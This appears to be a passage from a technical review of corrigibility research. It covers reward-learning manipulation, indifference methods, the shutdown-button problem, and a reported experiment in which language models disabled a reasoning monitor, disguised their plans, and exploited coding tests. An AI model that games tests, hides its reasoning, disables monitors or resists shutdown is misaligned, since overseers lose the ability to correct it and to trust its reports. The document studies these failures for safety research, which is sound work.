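2. The child asks the father and hears "doctor". Again two environments remain, equally likely: the one where both say doctor, and the one where the mother says banker and the father doctor. The child is now certain of the doctor function, so that function has probability 1 in both, and *p* = 0.

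*p* can't be both 1 and 0, so no such η exists and the process is influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

The same reasoning applies to any other prior. The rule is uninfluenceable only if the parents have no chance of disagreeing. It is unriggable if and only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that only the mother says "banker" and a 20% chance that only the father does. The mother then says "banker" 10 percentage points more often than the father, so asking her yields 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 more expected reward. Unless asking her also reduces the child's reward by at least that much, the child has a reason to choose her that has nothing to do with her judgment.

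### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still manipulate what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides its color and its reward function. On heads, it plays White and gets a reward of 1 if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and gets 1 if White doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but leaves the colors unchanged.

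Each reward function has a probability of ½ whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing White gets its reward when White fails to win, and an agent playing Black gets it when White wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose the agent would earn its reward in 50% of its games by playing to win without the swap, and in 99% by playing to lose after it. The swap then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99, so the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose.

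Averaging the reward functions hides this because it ignores which function goes with which color. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with treatment effects in statistics. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, though it affects all of them. Unriggability is like the agent's behavior having no effect on its reward function on average, while uninfluenceability is like it having no effect in any case. When the child switches from the mother to the father, the career changes from banker to doctor in one environment and from doctor to banker in the other, so the changes cancel in the average.

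The manipulation can be much less dramatic than in the chess example. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant which chore to do. The infant answers at random, and the robot obeys the first answer it gets. All four combinations of the adult's and infant's answers are equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The infant is one square closer, so the robot asks the infant and does what the adult wants only half the time.

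Extra information can also turn an unriggable process into a riggable one. If the child with four equally likely pairs overhears that the mother favors banking and the father medicine, its situation becomes the one in the last row of the table. An uninfluenceable process doesn't have this weakness, because the environment alone determines the reward function, and a hint about the environment only brings the agent closer to learning that function.

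### When the two conditions coincide

Despite these differences, Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process is always equivalent, in a limited sense, to an uninfluenceable one. Their Theorem 4 starts from any process that is unriggable for a prior ξ. It establishes that there is another process, with its own prior and possibly a larger set of environments, that meets three conditions:

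- every observation has the same probability as before, after any history and action;
- the expectation e(hₙ) is the same after every complete history;
- the new process is uninfluenceable.

Equal expectations mean equal values for every policy, so the two processes make the same behavior optimal.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses the child's case to explain why one might expect this. The child hears only one answer. Whether the parents always agree or all four pairs are equally likely, that answer is "banker" half the time, whichever parent gives it. Every history therefore has the same probability under both priors and leads to the same reward function. The child can't tell the two situations apart from anything it observes in the episode, so it has no reason to act differently in them.

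The equivalent process may be strange, though. If we keep all four environments, one rule that works assigns twice the banker function where both parents say "banker", twice the doctor function where both say "doctor", and a reward of zero where they disagree. When the mother says "banker", the child averages twice the banker function with zero and gets the banker function. But this rule implies that a child whose parents disagree should want nothing, which nobody would propose.

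Sometimes even the environments have to be artificial. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child decides whose to follow, and then the child sees both notes and so knows exactly which environment it is in. When the notes disagree, the answer in that environment would have to be banker if the child chose one parent and doctor if it chose the other, which is the same contradiction as before. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16, and the impossible ones offset one another, so the child still sees each pair of notes as often as before.

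Making the chess agent's learning process uninfluenceable also requires adding environments in which the coin's result depends on whether the agent made the swap. The agent would still make the swap, because the theorem preserves optimal behavior even when it is bad. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process for its safety should therefore ask whether the process depends on facts that could be true.

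### Giving up reward for certain

With a riggable learning process, an agent may do something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Suppose that asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Banker function | Doctor function | Function the child adopts | Child's score |
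|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns, so a future banker and a future doctor should both want to avoid the cost of asking the mother. The child asks her anyway, because it scores that choice with the banker function and asking the father with the doctor function, and 9 is more than 1. It would still ask her at any cost below 9. This policy maximizes V(π), so the child isn't miscalculating.

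Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy if, from some history onward, every possible outcome of the second earns more reward than every possible outcome of the first, under every reward function that the learning process could select. They prove that an optimal policy never does this when the learning process is unriggable.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice. Without the penalty of 1, the child still picks its own career but gives nothing up. Theorem 7 therefore allows for relabeling, which keeps the learning rule but replaces each reward function with a new one, so that a mixture of old functions becomes the same mixture of their replacements. The theorem shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabeling makes the agent's optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

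The proof constructs the relabeling. If a process is riggable, there is some history after which two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to different average reward functions. The relabeling uses new functions that each assign exactly 1 less reward to *a* than to *b*. Their levels are set so that the average function the agent expects after *a* assigns 1 to *a* and 2 to *b*, while the one it expects after *b* assigns −1 to *a* and 0 to *b*. The agent compares 1 for *a* with 0 for *b* and takes *a*, although *b* earns more reward under every function. The child's table has the same structure with different numbers.

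Theorem 7 is useful because it shows that the fault lies in the learning rule. A designer may test a riggable rule with one set of rewards and see nothing wrong, but the same rule with other rewards can produce an agent that gives up reward to get a favorable answer. Such an agent may also refuse to learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld experiments, one agent avoided both parents because it knew they would recommend the less rewarding career.

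They also describe an algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the reward function after each action to keep the average from changing. Suppose a child who asks nobody becomes a banker, while one who asks is equally likely to hear "banker" or "doctor". Without the correction, asking would shift the average from the banker function to an even mixture of the banker and doctor functions. With it, a child who hears "banker" pursues 1½ times the banker function minus half the doctor function, and a child who hears "doctor" pursues half of each. These average out to the banker function, so the process is unriggable. But the child who hears "doctor" only half follows the advice, and the one who hears "banker" now has a reason to avoid success as a doctor. Their other repair uses the answers that people would have given under a default policy, which makes the process uninfluenceable.

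### Learning a fact, and learning the right one

Even an uninfluenceable process can teach the agent the wrong thing. Examples include "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite", "do what the infant says" and a fixed reward function. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a less obvious case, based on the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An agent has to learn whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is learning a fact about the world, but it will draw the wrong conclusion half the time.

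The more careful method is to work out which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and accept the answer. This method is riggable. If the agent suspects that the truthful guard will say "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can put off finding out for certain which guard is truthful, or force that guard to say "death" before asking the question.

A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that the theory doesn't exclude manipulation of people. For example, an agent might have a fixed reward function that counts how often its teacher smiles. The agent can't influence this reward function, so the process meets both conditions, but the agent has a strong motive to drug the teacher. The objection is correct, because both conditions concern how the agent gets its reward function, and an agent with a bad one can still have strong reasons to interfere with people. Uninfluenceability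 removes only the motive to interfere with them in order to change what the agent learns.

Both conditions also depend on the prior ξ and on what the agent can do. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, whose title uses an older name for reward tampering, describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, it can't change whether a user knows it. If it can write any message, it can tell everyone the password and let them all in. A commenter replied, correctly, that knowing the password was always a poor stand-in for having permission, but permission is harder to measure. If the designers' model of the bot leaves out its ability to reveal the password, they will classify the learning process as uninfluenceable when it is riggable.

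### The same problem in a causal diagram

Everitt and Hutter study the same problem with causal influence diagrams, and Armstrong's post translates between the two approaches. Everitt and Hutter divide the agent's observations into states, which the reward function evaluates, and data, the feedback the agent uses to infer the reward function. The intended parameter Θ\* is a separate hidden variable that influences the data. Armstrong and colleagues use a single stream of observations, and their environment μ includes whatever determines people's answers. As Armstrong explains, μ therefore corresponds to Everitt and Hutter's environment combined with Θ\*, and ρ corresponds to their rule for inferring a reward function from data. Riggability is close to what Everitt and Hutter call a feedback tampering incentive.

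One of their examples fits both descriptions. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, each intended parameter is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An expert reports both correctly, a fool always reports +1 for both, and the agent believes whatever it is told. For each parameter, the agent expects to learn an average value of 0 if it visits the expert and +1 if it visits the fool, so the process is riggable. With one diamond and two rocks, and room for all of them in the goal area, the fool's answer lets the agent collect a reward of 3 per step. After the expert's answer, it collects only the objects worth +1, for an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 per step, so it goes to the fool.

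A diagram is easier to check than a sum over all policies and histories, but it doesn't show when effects cancel. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the diagram for the child still has a path from the choice of parent through the answer to the reward function, but the algebra shows that the average stays the same. The chess agent is a reason not to find that very reassuring.

The approaches also treat the intended reward function differently. Everitt and Hutter include it as a variable in their model, so one can ask whether the agent has learned it correctly. Armstrong and colleagues have no such variable, and the designers must choose a ρ or an η that connects facts about the world to reward functions. This fits the earlier result that behavior alone doesn't reveal what people want, so someone has to supply the connection. An agent can follow that connection perfectly even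 if it was badly chosen.

Choosing a learning rule in advance is hard. Even a simple rule like "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that still work when the agent would benefit from a loose reading. Designers would want to correct the rule as its faults appear, but the agent can influence those corrections because its actions affect what people see and hear. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". They leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

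## Armstrong and O'Rourke's indifference methods

One way to let people correct a running agent's reward function is to leave the decision with them and adjust the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by steering them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe five methods of this kind, which serve three aims:

- **Event-dependent rewards.** The agent's reward depends on some event, such as a person's instruction, but the agent has no motive to change the probability of that event.
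- **Effective disbelief.** The agent acts as if some event could never happen.
- **Seamless transition.** The agent pursues one reward function up to a certain time and another one afterwards, and until then it neither seeks nor resists the change.

These methods require someone to supply the candidate reward functions and choose the event that decides between them, because none of the methods infers a reward function from behavior. But they work even on reward functions too complicated for anyone to understand, since they only add, weight or cancel whole reward functions.

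### A detonator and a random event

The idea began with a thought experiment about a powerful AI and a person with a finger on a detonator. If being blown up would cost the AI utility, it has a reason to disarm the explosives or get control of the person. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing that reason. He makes the AI indifferent to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, and arranges for X to set off the explosives with very high probability. Let *u* be the AI's original utility function, and let E be the set of all possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. In the worlds where X = 1, the AI's utility becomes

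*v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀),*

where U(E₁) is the average utility in E if X = 1 and U(E₀) is the average if X = 0. In all other worlds, *v* equals *u*.

If an AI expects a utility of 0 when the explosives go off and 100 when they fail, the rule adds 100 to its utility when they go off. Both outcomes are then worth 100, so the AI gains nothing by disarming the explosives. If it ever turns against people, it will probably leave the explosives alone, since disarming them would only complicate its plan.

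Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, U(E₀) would be undefined, because it would be an average over worlds with zero probability. He also warns that an AI able to rewrite itself might keep the adjustment but defeat its purpose, for example by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where the event never happens.

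A wiki entry on *utility indifference* calls it the first technical proposal, though an unsuccessful one, for any part of corrigibility, the property of cooperating with correction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) then applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and would otherwise manipulate the learning.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke use one example throughout. A concert venue sells alcohol, which only people aged 18 or over may legally drink. A robot at the entrance meets each attendee, who is equally likely to be an adult or a minor and whose appearance matches their age group two times in three. The robot can give the attendee a wristband, withhold it, or check their ID, which always leads to the right decision. If the robot doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will do so afterwards. If the human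 finds a mistake, they correct it and the robot loses 1 unit of reward. The robot also loses 1 for checking an ID, because this bothers the attendee. Later, the same robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

Each reward works well on its own. At the entrance, giving a wristband to someone who looks like an adult has an expected loss of ⅓ × 1/100 = 1/300, compared with 2/300 for withholding it and 1 for checking the ID. A robot with only the entrance reward therefore sorts people by appearance. With only the bar reward, it serves exactly those who have wristbands.

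The trouble comes from adding the two rewards together:

- If the robot sorts honestly by appearance, half of the attendees end up with wristbands. It missorts a third of them, and a human catches 1% of these mistakes. Its expected reward per attendee is ½ − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50.
- If it gives everyone a wristband, it loses a sale and pays a penalty only when the attendee is a minor and a human checks, which has probability ½ × 1/100 = 1/200. Its expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

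So the robot gives everyone a wristband and ends up serving 99% of minors, compared with 33% under honest sorting. It can do this because it largely controls who gets the wristbands that should determine whom it serves.

### Making the reward depend on an event

Armstrong and O'Rourke represent an event X by an indicator I_X, which is the probability that X happened given a complete history. I_X is 1 if X certainly happened, 0 if it certainly didn't, and between 0 and 1 if the history doesn't settle the matter. As with learning processes, they call an event unriggable if, after any history, its expected probability is the same for every policy.

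The simplest method, the **compound reward**, weights each reward function by an unriggable event:

*R = I_X₀ × R₀ + I_X₁ × R₁ + …*

The agent can't shift these weights on average. "The attendee is an adult" qualifies as an event here, but "the attendee has a wristband" doesn't, because the robot hands out the wristbands. Being unriggable isn't always enough, though. A compound reward would not stop the chess agent from swapping its two reward functions.

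The **policy counterfactual** builds a suitable event out of a riggable one. The designers choose a default policy π₀ and replace X with Y, the event that X would have happened if the agent had always followed π₀. After a history *h*,

*I_Y(h) = Σ P(s₀ | h) × P(X | s₀, π₀),*

where the sum runs over possible initial states s₀. The agent's actions can help it find out what the initial state was, but they can't change it. Y is therefore not only unriggable but uninfluenceable.

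A good default policy for the robot is to check every ID. Y then means that the attendee would have a wristband if the robot had checked their ID, which is true of adults and false of minors. Serving an adult now earns 1 and serving a minor loses 1, regardless of who actually has a wristband. Giving wristbands to everyone and serving all who keep them has an expected reward of 0, because the gains from adults and the losses from minors cancel out. Sorting by appearance has an expected reward of 1/6, so the robot does that instead.

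Nobody has to run the default policy, so it doesn't matter that a robot that always chose the ID-check action would average −1 under the original reward. But the default does have to distinguish adults from minors. If it were "give everyone a wristband", the event would still be uninfluenceable, but an adult would have a wristband with probability 1 and a minor with probability 0.99. Serving a minor would then earn 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the robot would serve everybody.

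With this method, the robot treats the actual wristband only as evidence of age. If it withheld a wristband from someone who looked like an adult, it would still serve them at the bar, because they are probably an adult. Designers who want a person's actual decision to control the agent need a different method.

The **causal counterfactual** keeps the actual event X in control. It uses two unriggable stand-ins, Y₁ for X and Y₀ for its opposite, and the reward

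*R = I_Y₁ × R₁ + I_Y₀ × R₀.*

The stand-ins have to meet three conditions. After any history, the probability of Y₁ must be no higher than the lowest probability any policy can give X, and the same must hold for Y₀ and the opposite of X. Each stand-in must be statistically independent of the reward function it multiplies. At least one stand-in must always remain possible. Once X is certain, the first condition makes Y₀ impossible, so only R₁ counts. Independence then ensures that the agent maximizes R₁ in general, not just when Y₁ happens. For example, if staff checked IDs only on quiet nights, a robot relying on those checks might plan for quiet nights.

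For the robot, Y₁ is "the attendee is an adult and a human checks their ID", and Y₀ is "the attendee is a minor and a human checks their ID". The drink reward now counts only for the 1% of people whom a human checks, and the robot usually doesn't know who they are. Take an attendee who looks like a minor:

1. With probability ⅓ × 1/100 = 1/300, this person is an adult whom a human will check. Such a person always ends up with a wristband, so the robot can expect 1/300 in drink reward whatever it does at the entrance.
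2. A minor whom a human checks always ends up without a wristband, so giving one to a minor never leads to a sale that counts.
3. Giving the wristband risks a penalty with probability 2/300, and withholding it with probability 1/300. The robot withholds it.

At the bar, the robot follows the actual wristband. Someone who looked like an adult and still has the wristband has a 2/299 chance of being an adult whom a human checked and can't be a minor whom a human checked, so serving them has a small positive expected reward. Serving someone who looked like a minor and has no wristband has an equally small negative expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof treats the drink as independent of the human check. This isn't quite right, because the robot sees the wristband before deciding whether to serve, but the calculation above leads to the same behavior.

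### Acting as if an event could not happen

An agent that is sure a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent with accurate beliefs that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet costs it nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 generalizes this. If Z is unriggable, an agent that maximizes R while treating Z as impossible behaves exactly like an agent with ordinary beliefs that maximizes

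*R′ = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R,*

where *c* is any constant. The expected value of R′ is P(Z) × c, plus 1 − P(Z) times the expected value of R given that Z doesn't happen. The agent can't change P(Z) or *c*, so all it can improve is the last factor. If Z were riggable, the agent could also gain by bringing Z about whenever *c* was more than it expected to earn otherwise.

Let Z be "no human checks this attendee", with *c* = 0. The robot now acts as if a human will check everyone. In that case, every wrong decision at the entrance would reduce its reward by 1, and every wristband would be correct by the time the attendee reached the bar. Sorting by appearance would earn ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, and giving everyone a wristband would earn ½ − ½ = 0, so the robot sorts by appearance, even though a human checks only one person in a hundred.

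The robot would also make terrible bets. If its reward R included winnings and losses, it would bet 100 to win 1 that a human will check the next attendee. The true expected result is 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.99, but R′ leaves out the losses because they occur only when no human checks.

### Changing the reward partway through

The robot's two tasks come one after the other, so it could also pursue the entrance reward first and switch to the drink reward afterwards. If it knows about the switch, it will hand out extra wristbands to prepare for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prevent this with a **corrective reward**, which the agent receives once, just after the change from R to R′:

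*C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h).*

Here *h* is the history so far and π is the agent's own policy. V\*(R, h) is the highest total reward the agent could have expected if it had kept R, and V(R′, π, h) is what it now expects under R′. Before the change, the agent expects to receive R′ plus C. The two terms in R′ cancel, leaving V\*(R, h), so it acts as if it will pursue R forever. After the change, the agent has already received C, so only R′ matters. This is their Theorem 17.

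When the robot switches tasks, a person with a wristband is worth 1 to it at the bar, and a person without one is worth 0. The corrective reward subtracts that amount in advance, so only the penalties affect what the robot does at the entrance. Sorting people by appearance minimizes those penalties.

The table gives the robot's expected reward per attendee from two policies under each method. In both policies, the robot serves only people with wristbands.

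| Reward | Sort by appearance | Give everyone a wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum of the two rewards | 149/300 | 99/100 |
| Policy counterfactual | 1/6 | 0 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1/600 | 0 |
| Effective disbelief | 1/600 | 0 |
| Corrective reward | −1/300 | −1/200 |

Each method reverses the original ranking, but some by a very small margin. If the difference is 1/600, a robot that had to learn from experience would need thousands of attendees to tell which policy was better.

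Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the corrective reward C, so it has no reason to keep C in place. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the future reward, for some small ε, which would make C more stable. How small ε has to be depends on the task, and it must be smaller when the human checks less often. For an attendee who looks like a minor, giving a wristband raises the probability of a later sale by 0.99 and the probability of a penalty by 1/300. The robot stays honest only if 0.99 × ε is less than 1/300, so ε has to be below about 0.0034.

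Corrective rewards can also help an agent learn correctly when people interrupt it. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates its estimate of an action using the value of the next action. If a person forces a poor next action, the estimate drops, and the agent learns to avoid situations where people interrupt. Suppose the agent's own next action would have been worth 10 and the forced one is worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the interruption lowers the estimate by 0.1 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.72, and a corrective reward adds this back. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, needs no correction because it updates as if the best action will come next. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes such agents as effectively disregarding the possibility that anyone will change their software.

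### Whose estimates to use

All these calculations assume that the agent knows the true probabilities of everything in its environment. If it doesn't, Armstrong and O'Rourke say the designers should use the agent's estimates, because the adjustment has to cancel what the agent expects. If the robot expects to earn 1 for each wristband and the designers subtract 0.9, it still expects to gain 0.1 per wristband. That is about thirty times the limit on ε, so the robot would again give wristbands to everyone.

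But relying on the agent's estimates gives it a reason to distort them. The essay *Double indifference is better indifference* considers an agent that knows its reward function will change. The agent can gain by altering its own prediction process so that it overestimates the reward it would have received under the old function and underestimates the reward it will receive under the new one. Both errors increase its compensation. For example, a robot that predicted no sales would lose nothing to the corrective reward and then still receive a reward of 1 from each wristband.

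The essay proposes a second layer of compensation, which makes the agent indifferent to how a change in its predictions would affect the first layer. The agent can still benefit from better predictions in other ways. If its successive estimators agree on average, so that no estimator predicts bias in the next, the second layer is always zero and ordinary indifference is enough. An agent that can alter its own predictions doesn't automatically meet this condition.

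### Managing the news

The best-known criticism comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper that Armstrong co-authored. They study an agent with a shutdown button. It takes an action a₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus a compensation

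*f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].*

This has the same structure as the corrective reward. The agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the probability of a press. If someone presses it, the agent shuts down. Until then, the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, choosing its first action, a₁, to maximize E[U_N | not pressed; a₁].

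That certainty causes trouble when the agent can make the button depend on another event. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. The arm doesn't make heads more likely, but the agent values its plan as if heads were guaranteed. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from decision theory.

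If the coin were replaced with a lottery ticket, a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins would seem as good to the agent as a certain win. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button. If people tended to press the button after events that the agent considered good news, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency.

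*Double indifference is better indifference* answers this objection in a comment by its author. If the compensation depends on what has already happened, an agent that has seen tails gets only what tails was worth, which is 0. An agent with the arm therefore expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as without the arm. Armstrong and O'Rourke also calculate their corrective reward from the history at the time of the change.

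A commenter then found a case where the agent sees nothing before the change. The agent builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability, and can make one paperclip from each unit. If the original agent wants paperclips, this plan is worth 5.5 on average. But the agent can program the helper to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. Given that the button stays unpressed, the average is 8, so the compensation is also 8 and the plan appears to be worth 8.

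The author answered by returning to a random event that the agent can't control, as in the 2010 proposal. Pressing the button starts a change that has a small chance of failing, and the compensation is what the agent would expect if someone pressed the button but the change failed. The helper presses it only when it has 1 to 5 units, an average of 3. The plan is then worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5, and the agent gains nothing from it.

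This answers the objection but brings back the bad bets. The agent will bet at any odds against its utility function ever changing, a problem acknowledged in the same discussion. Soares and colleagues likewise say Armstrong's version avoids one of the failures they describe but still has the agent act on incorrect beliefs.

Those beliefs also affect how the agent expects people to behave. It plans for the rare case in which someone presses the button and nothing happens. People might then resort to bombs, which would give the agent a reason to protect itself against bombs. Another essay, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but finds this brittle and unrealistic. The agent ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen, including the usual connection between what people intend and what the button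 does.

### No reason to prepare

Soares and colleagues' second objection concerns machines that the agent builds. For example, an agent writing control software for heavy construction equipment could make the equipment stop when someone presses the shutdown button. Including this mechanism would lower U_N by 0.01, while leaving it out would lower U_S by 1,000 if someone pressed the button. The agent still leaves it out, because its compensation after a press would rise by the 1,000 lost under U_S plus the 0.01 gained under U_N. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain under U_N and however great the loss under U_S.

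They consider this harder to fix than the coin problem, because indifference depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses by being shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that a naive version of indifference likewise fails to make AI systems preserve shutdown in the agents they create.

Corrective rewards have the same effect in the concert venue. The robot at the entrance would spend no time setting out glasses for its shift at the bar, because C would cancel anything it gained by doing so. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that further research will go beyond indifference and produce agents that actively help people guide them toward better rewards.

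### Later versions of indifference

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, solves the problem of preparation. The agent considers one case in which its model sets the instruction to "continue" and another in which its model sets it to "shut down", regardless of what the agent has done to influence the instruction. It then maximizes the sum of the normal reward in the first case and the shutdown reward in the second. The arm no longer helps, because fixing the button in the model doesn't change the coin, which is worth 5 either way. The construction agent now gives up 0.01 of reward to avoid a loss of 1,000, because the shutdown case counts in full.

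Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when these methods keep people in control. They call a person vigilant if the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation. Both methods require that an agent indifferent to the instruction will leave the person vigilant. Ordinary utility indifference also requires that the agent can still shut down properly whatever it does first. Causal indifference requires only that some policy would allow this, because the agent has a reason to choose it.

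The assumption about vigilance can fail. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent to continue or to shut down. Left alone, the person gives the right instruction, but if the agent manipulates them, they may not ask for shutdown when they want it. Manipulation also directly increases the agent's reward, as it might for a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction the person gives. The person's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Indifference removes the agent's motive to manipulate people to influence their instructions, but the agent may have other motives to do so.

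The risk is greater when people give an agent many corrections rather than one instruction. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that learns from corrections has an incentive to manipulate people into removing restrictions that keep it from getting a higher score. Armstrong's essay *Indifference* extends the indifference method to several changes and several agents, making each agent indifferent to changes in its own reward function and the others'.

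Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a different method. The designers first let the agent refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so it doesn't need more elaborate ways of preventing updates. For each action, the agent estimates how much reward it would eventually get if it took that action and refused updates. It receives this amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them, and later rewards don't count.

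For example, an agent might be heading for a target that gives a reward of 10. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request. A detour to a button that disables such requests reduces its reward by 1.

| Action | Original expected reward | Reward after the transformation, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
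| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if someone requests it. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not anyone requests it.

Hudson also tested a version of this on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt gave them the ordinary goal of passing the tests and said they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still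 tried to cheat on the tests 92.2% of the time, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving the goal it already has.

Like earlier versions, this one depends on details of the setup. Hudson notes that it doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when the agent loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make the agent lose at least a little if it disrupts the update channel. The basic version doesn't ensure that any new agents the agent creates will accept updates. An extended version does, but it requires a list of all the actions that would create an agent that resists updates.

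## Planning with a present or a counterfactual reward function

Corrective rewards compensate an agent when people change its reward function. Two other proposals need no compensation, because the agent scores its plans with a reward function that its actions can't change. In one, the agent uses its present function, even though people may revise that function later. In the other, it uses the function people would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed default policy.

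### Scoring the future with the present function

A standard agent scores a future state Sₜ with the function it will have when it gets there, R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so it can raise its score by changing Θₜ. At time *k*, an agent that plans with its present function instead maximizes the expected value of

*R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ),*

where *m* is the last step of the episode. Θₖ already has its value when the agent chooses its action at time *k*, so nothing the agent does can affect it. If someone revises the function, the agent uses the new version from the next step on.

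Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimization, where "RF" stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent that can choose its own future decision rules will not choose to change its utility function if it judges every change by its present utility function and makes only changes that strictly increase the expected value.

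At the start of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the present reward function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The standard agent tampers so that it will be rewarded for having one diamond and two rocks in the goal area. The present function scores that outcome at only 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 it gives for the rocks alone. An agent that plans with the present function therefore leaves the parameter tiles alone.

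### Foreseeing a revision or ignoring it

An agent of this kind may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is revised, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and an agent can deal with it in two ways.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward function. It plans backward from the end of the episode, first finding the best final action for every state and every reward function it might have by then, then the best action before that, and so on. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would use its current reward function for all its remaining actions. Whenever someone changes the function, that assumption turns out to be wrong, and the agent makes a new plan.

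The table shows the reward per step that each agent expects in the grid once it has the objects in place.

| Plan | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk across the user tile | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Walk around the user | 2 | 2 | 2, but two steps later |
| Walk around the user and flip the diamond parameter | 3 | 1 | 2, but later still |

The TI-considering agent foresees that meeting the user will make it fetch the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. It has no incentive to rewrite its reward function, but a strong incentive to keep others from doing so.

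The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the shortest route. In Everitt and Hutter's layout, the agent has a wall on one side and the user directly below, and avoiding the user takes two extra steps. So the agent walks across the user tile, receives the correct reward function and gathers the diamond as intended.

This good result depends on where the user stands. If the user were two steps out of the way, the same agent would walk past them and gather rocks, because it doesn't expect a correction to change its behavior. It would also walk across a parameter tile if one lay on its shortest route. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't resist or seek corrections, and it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

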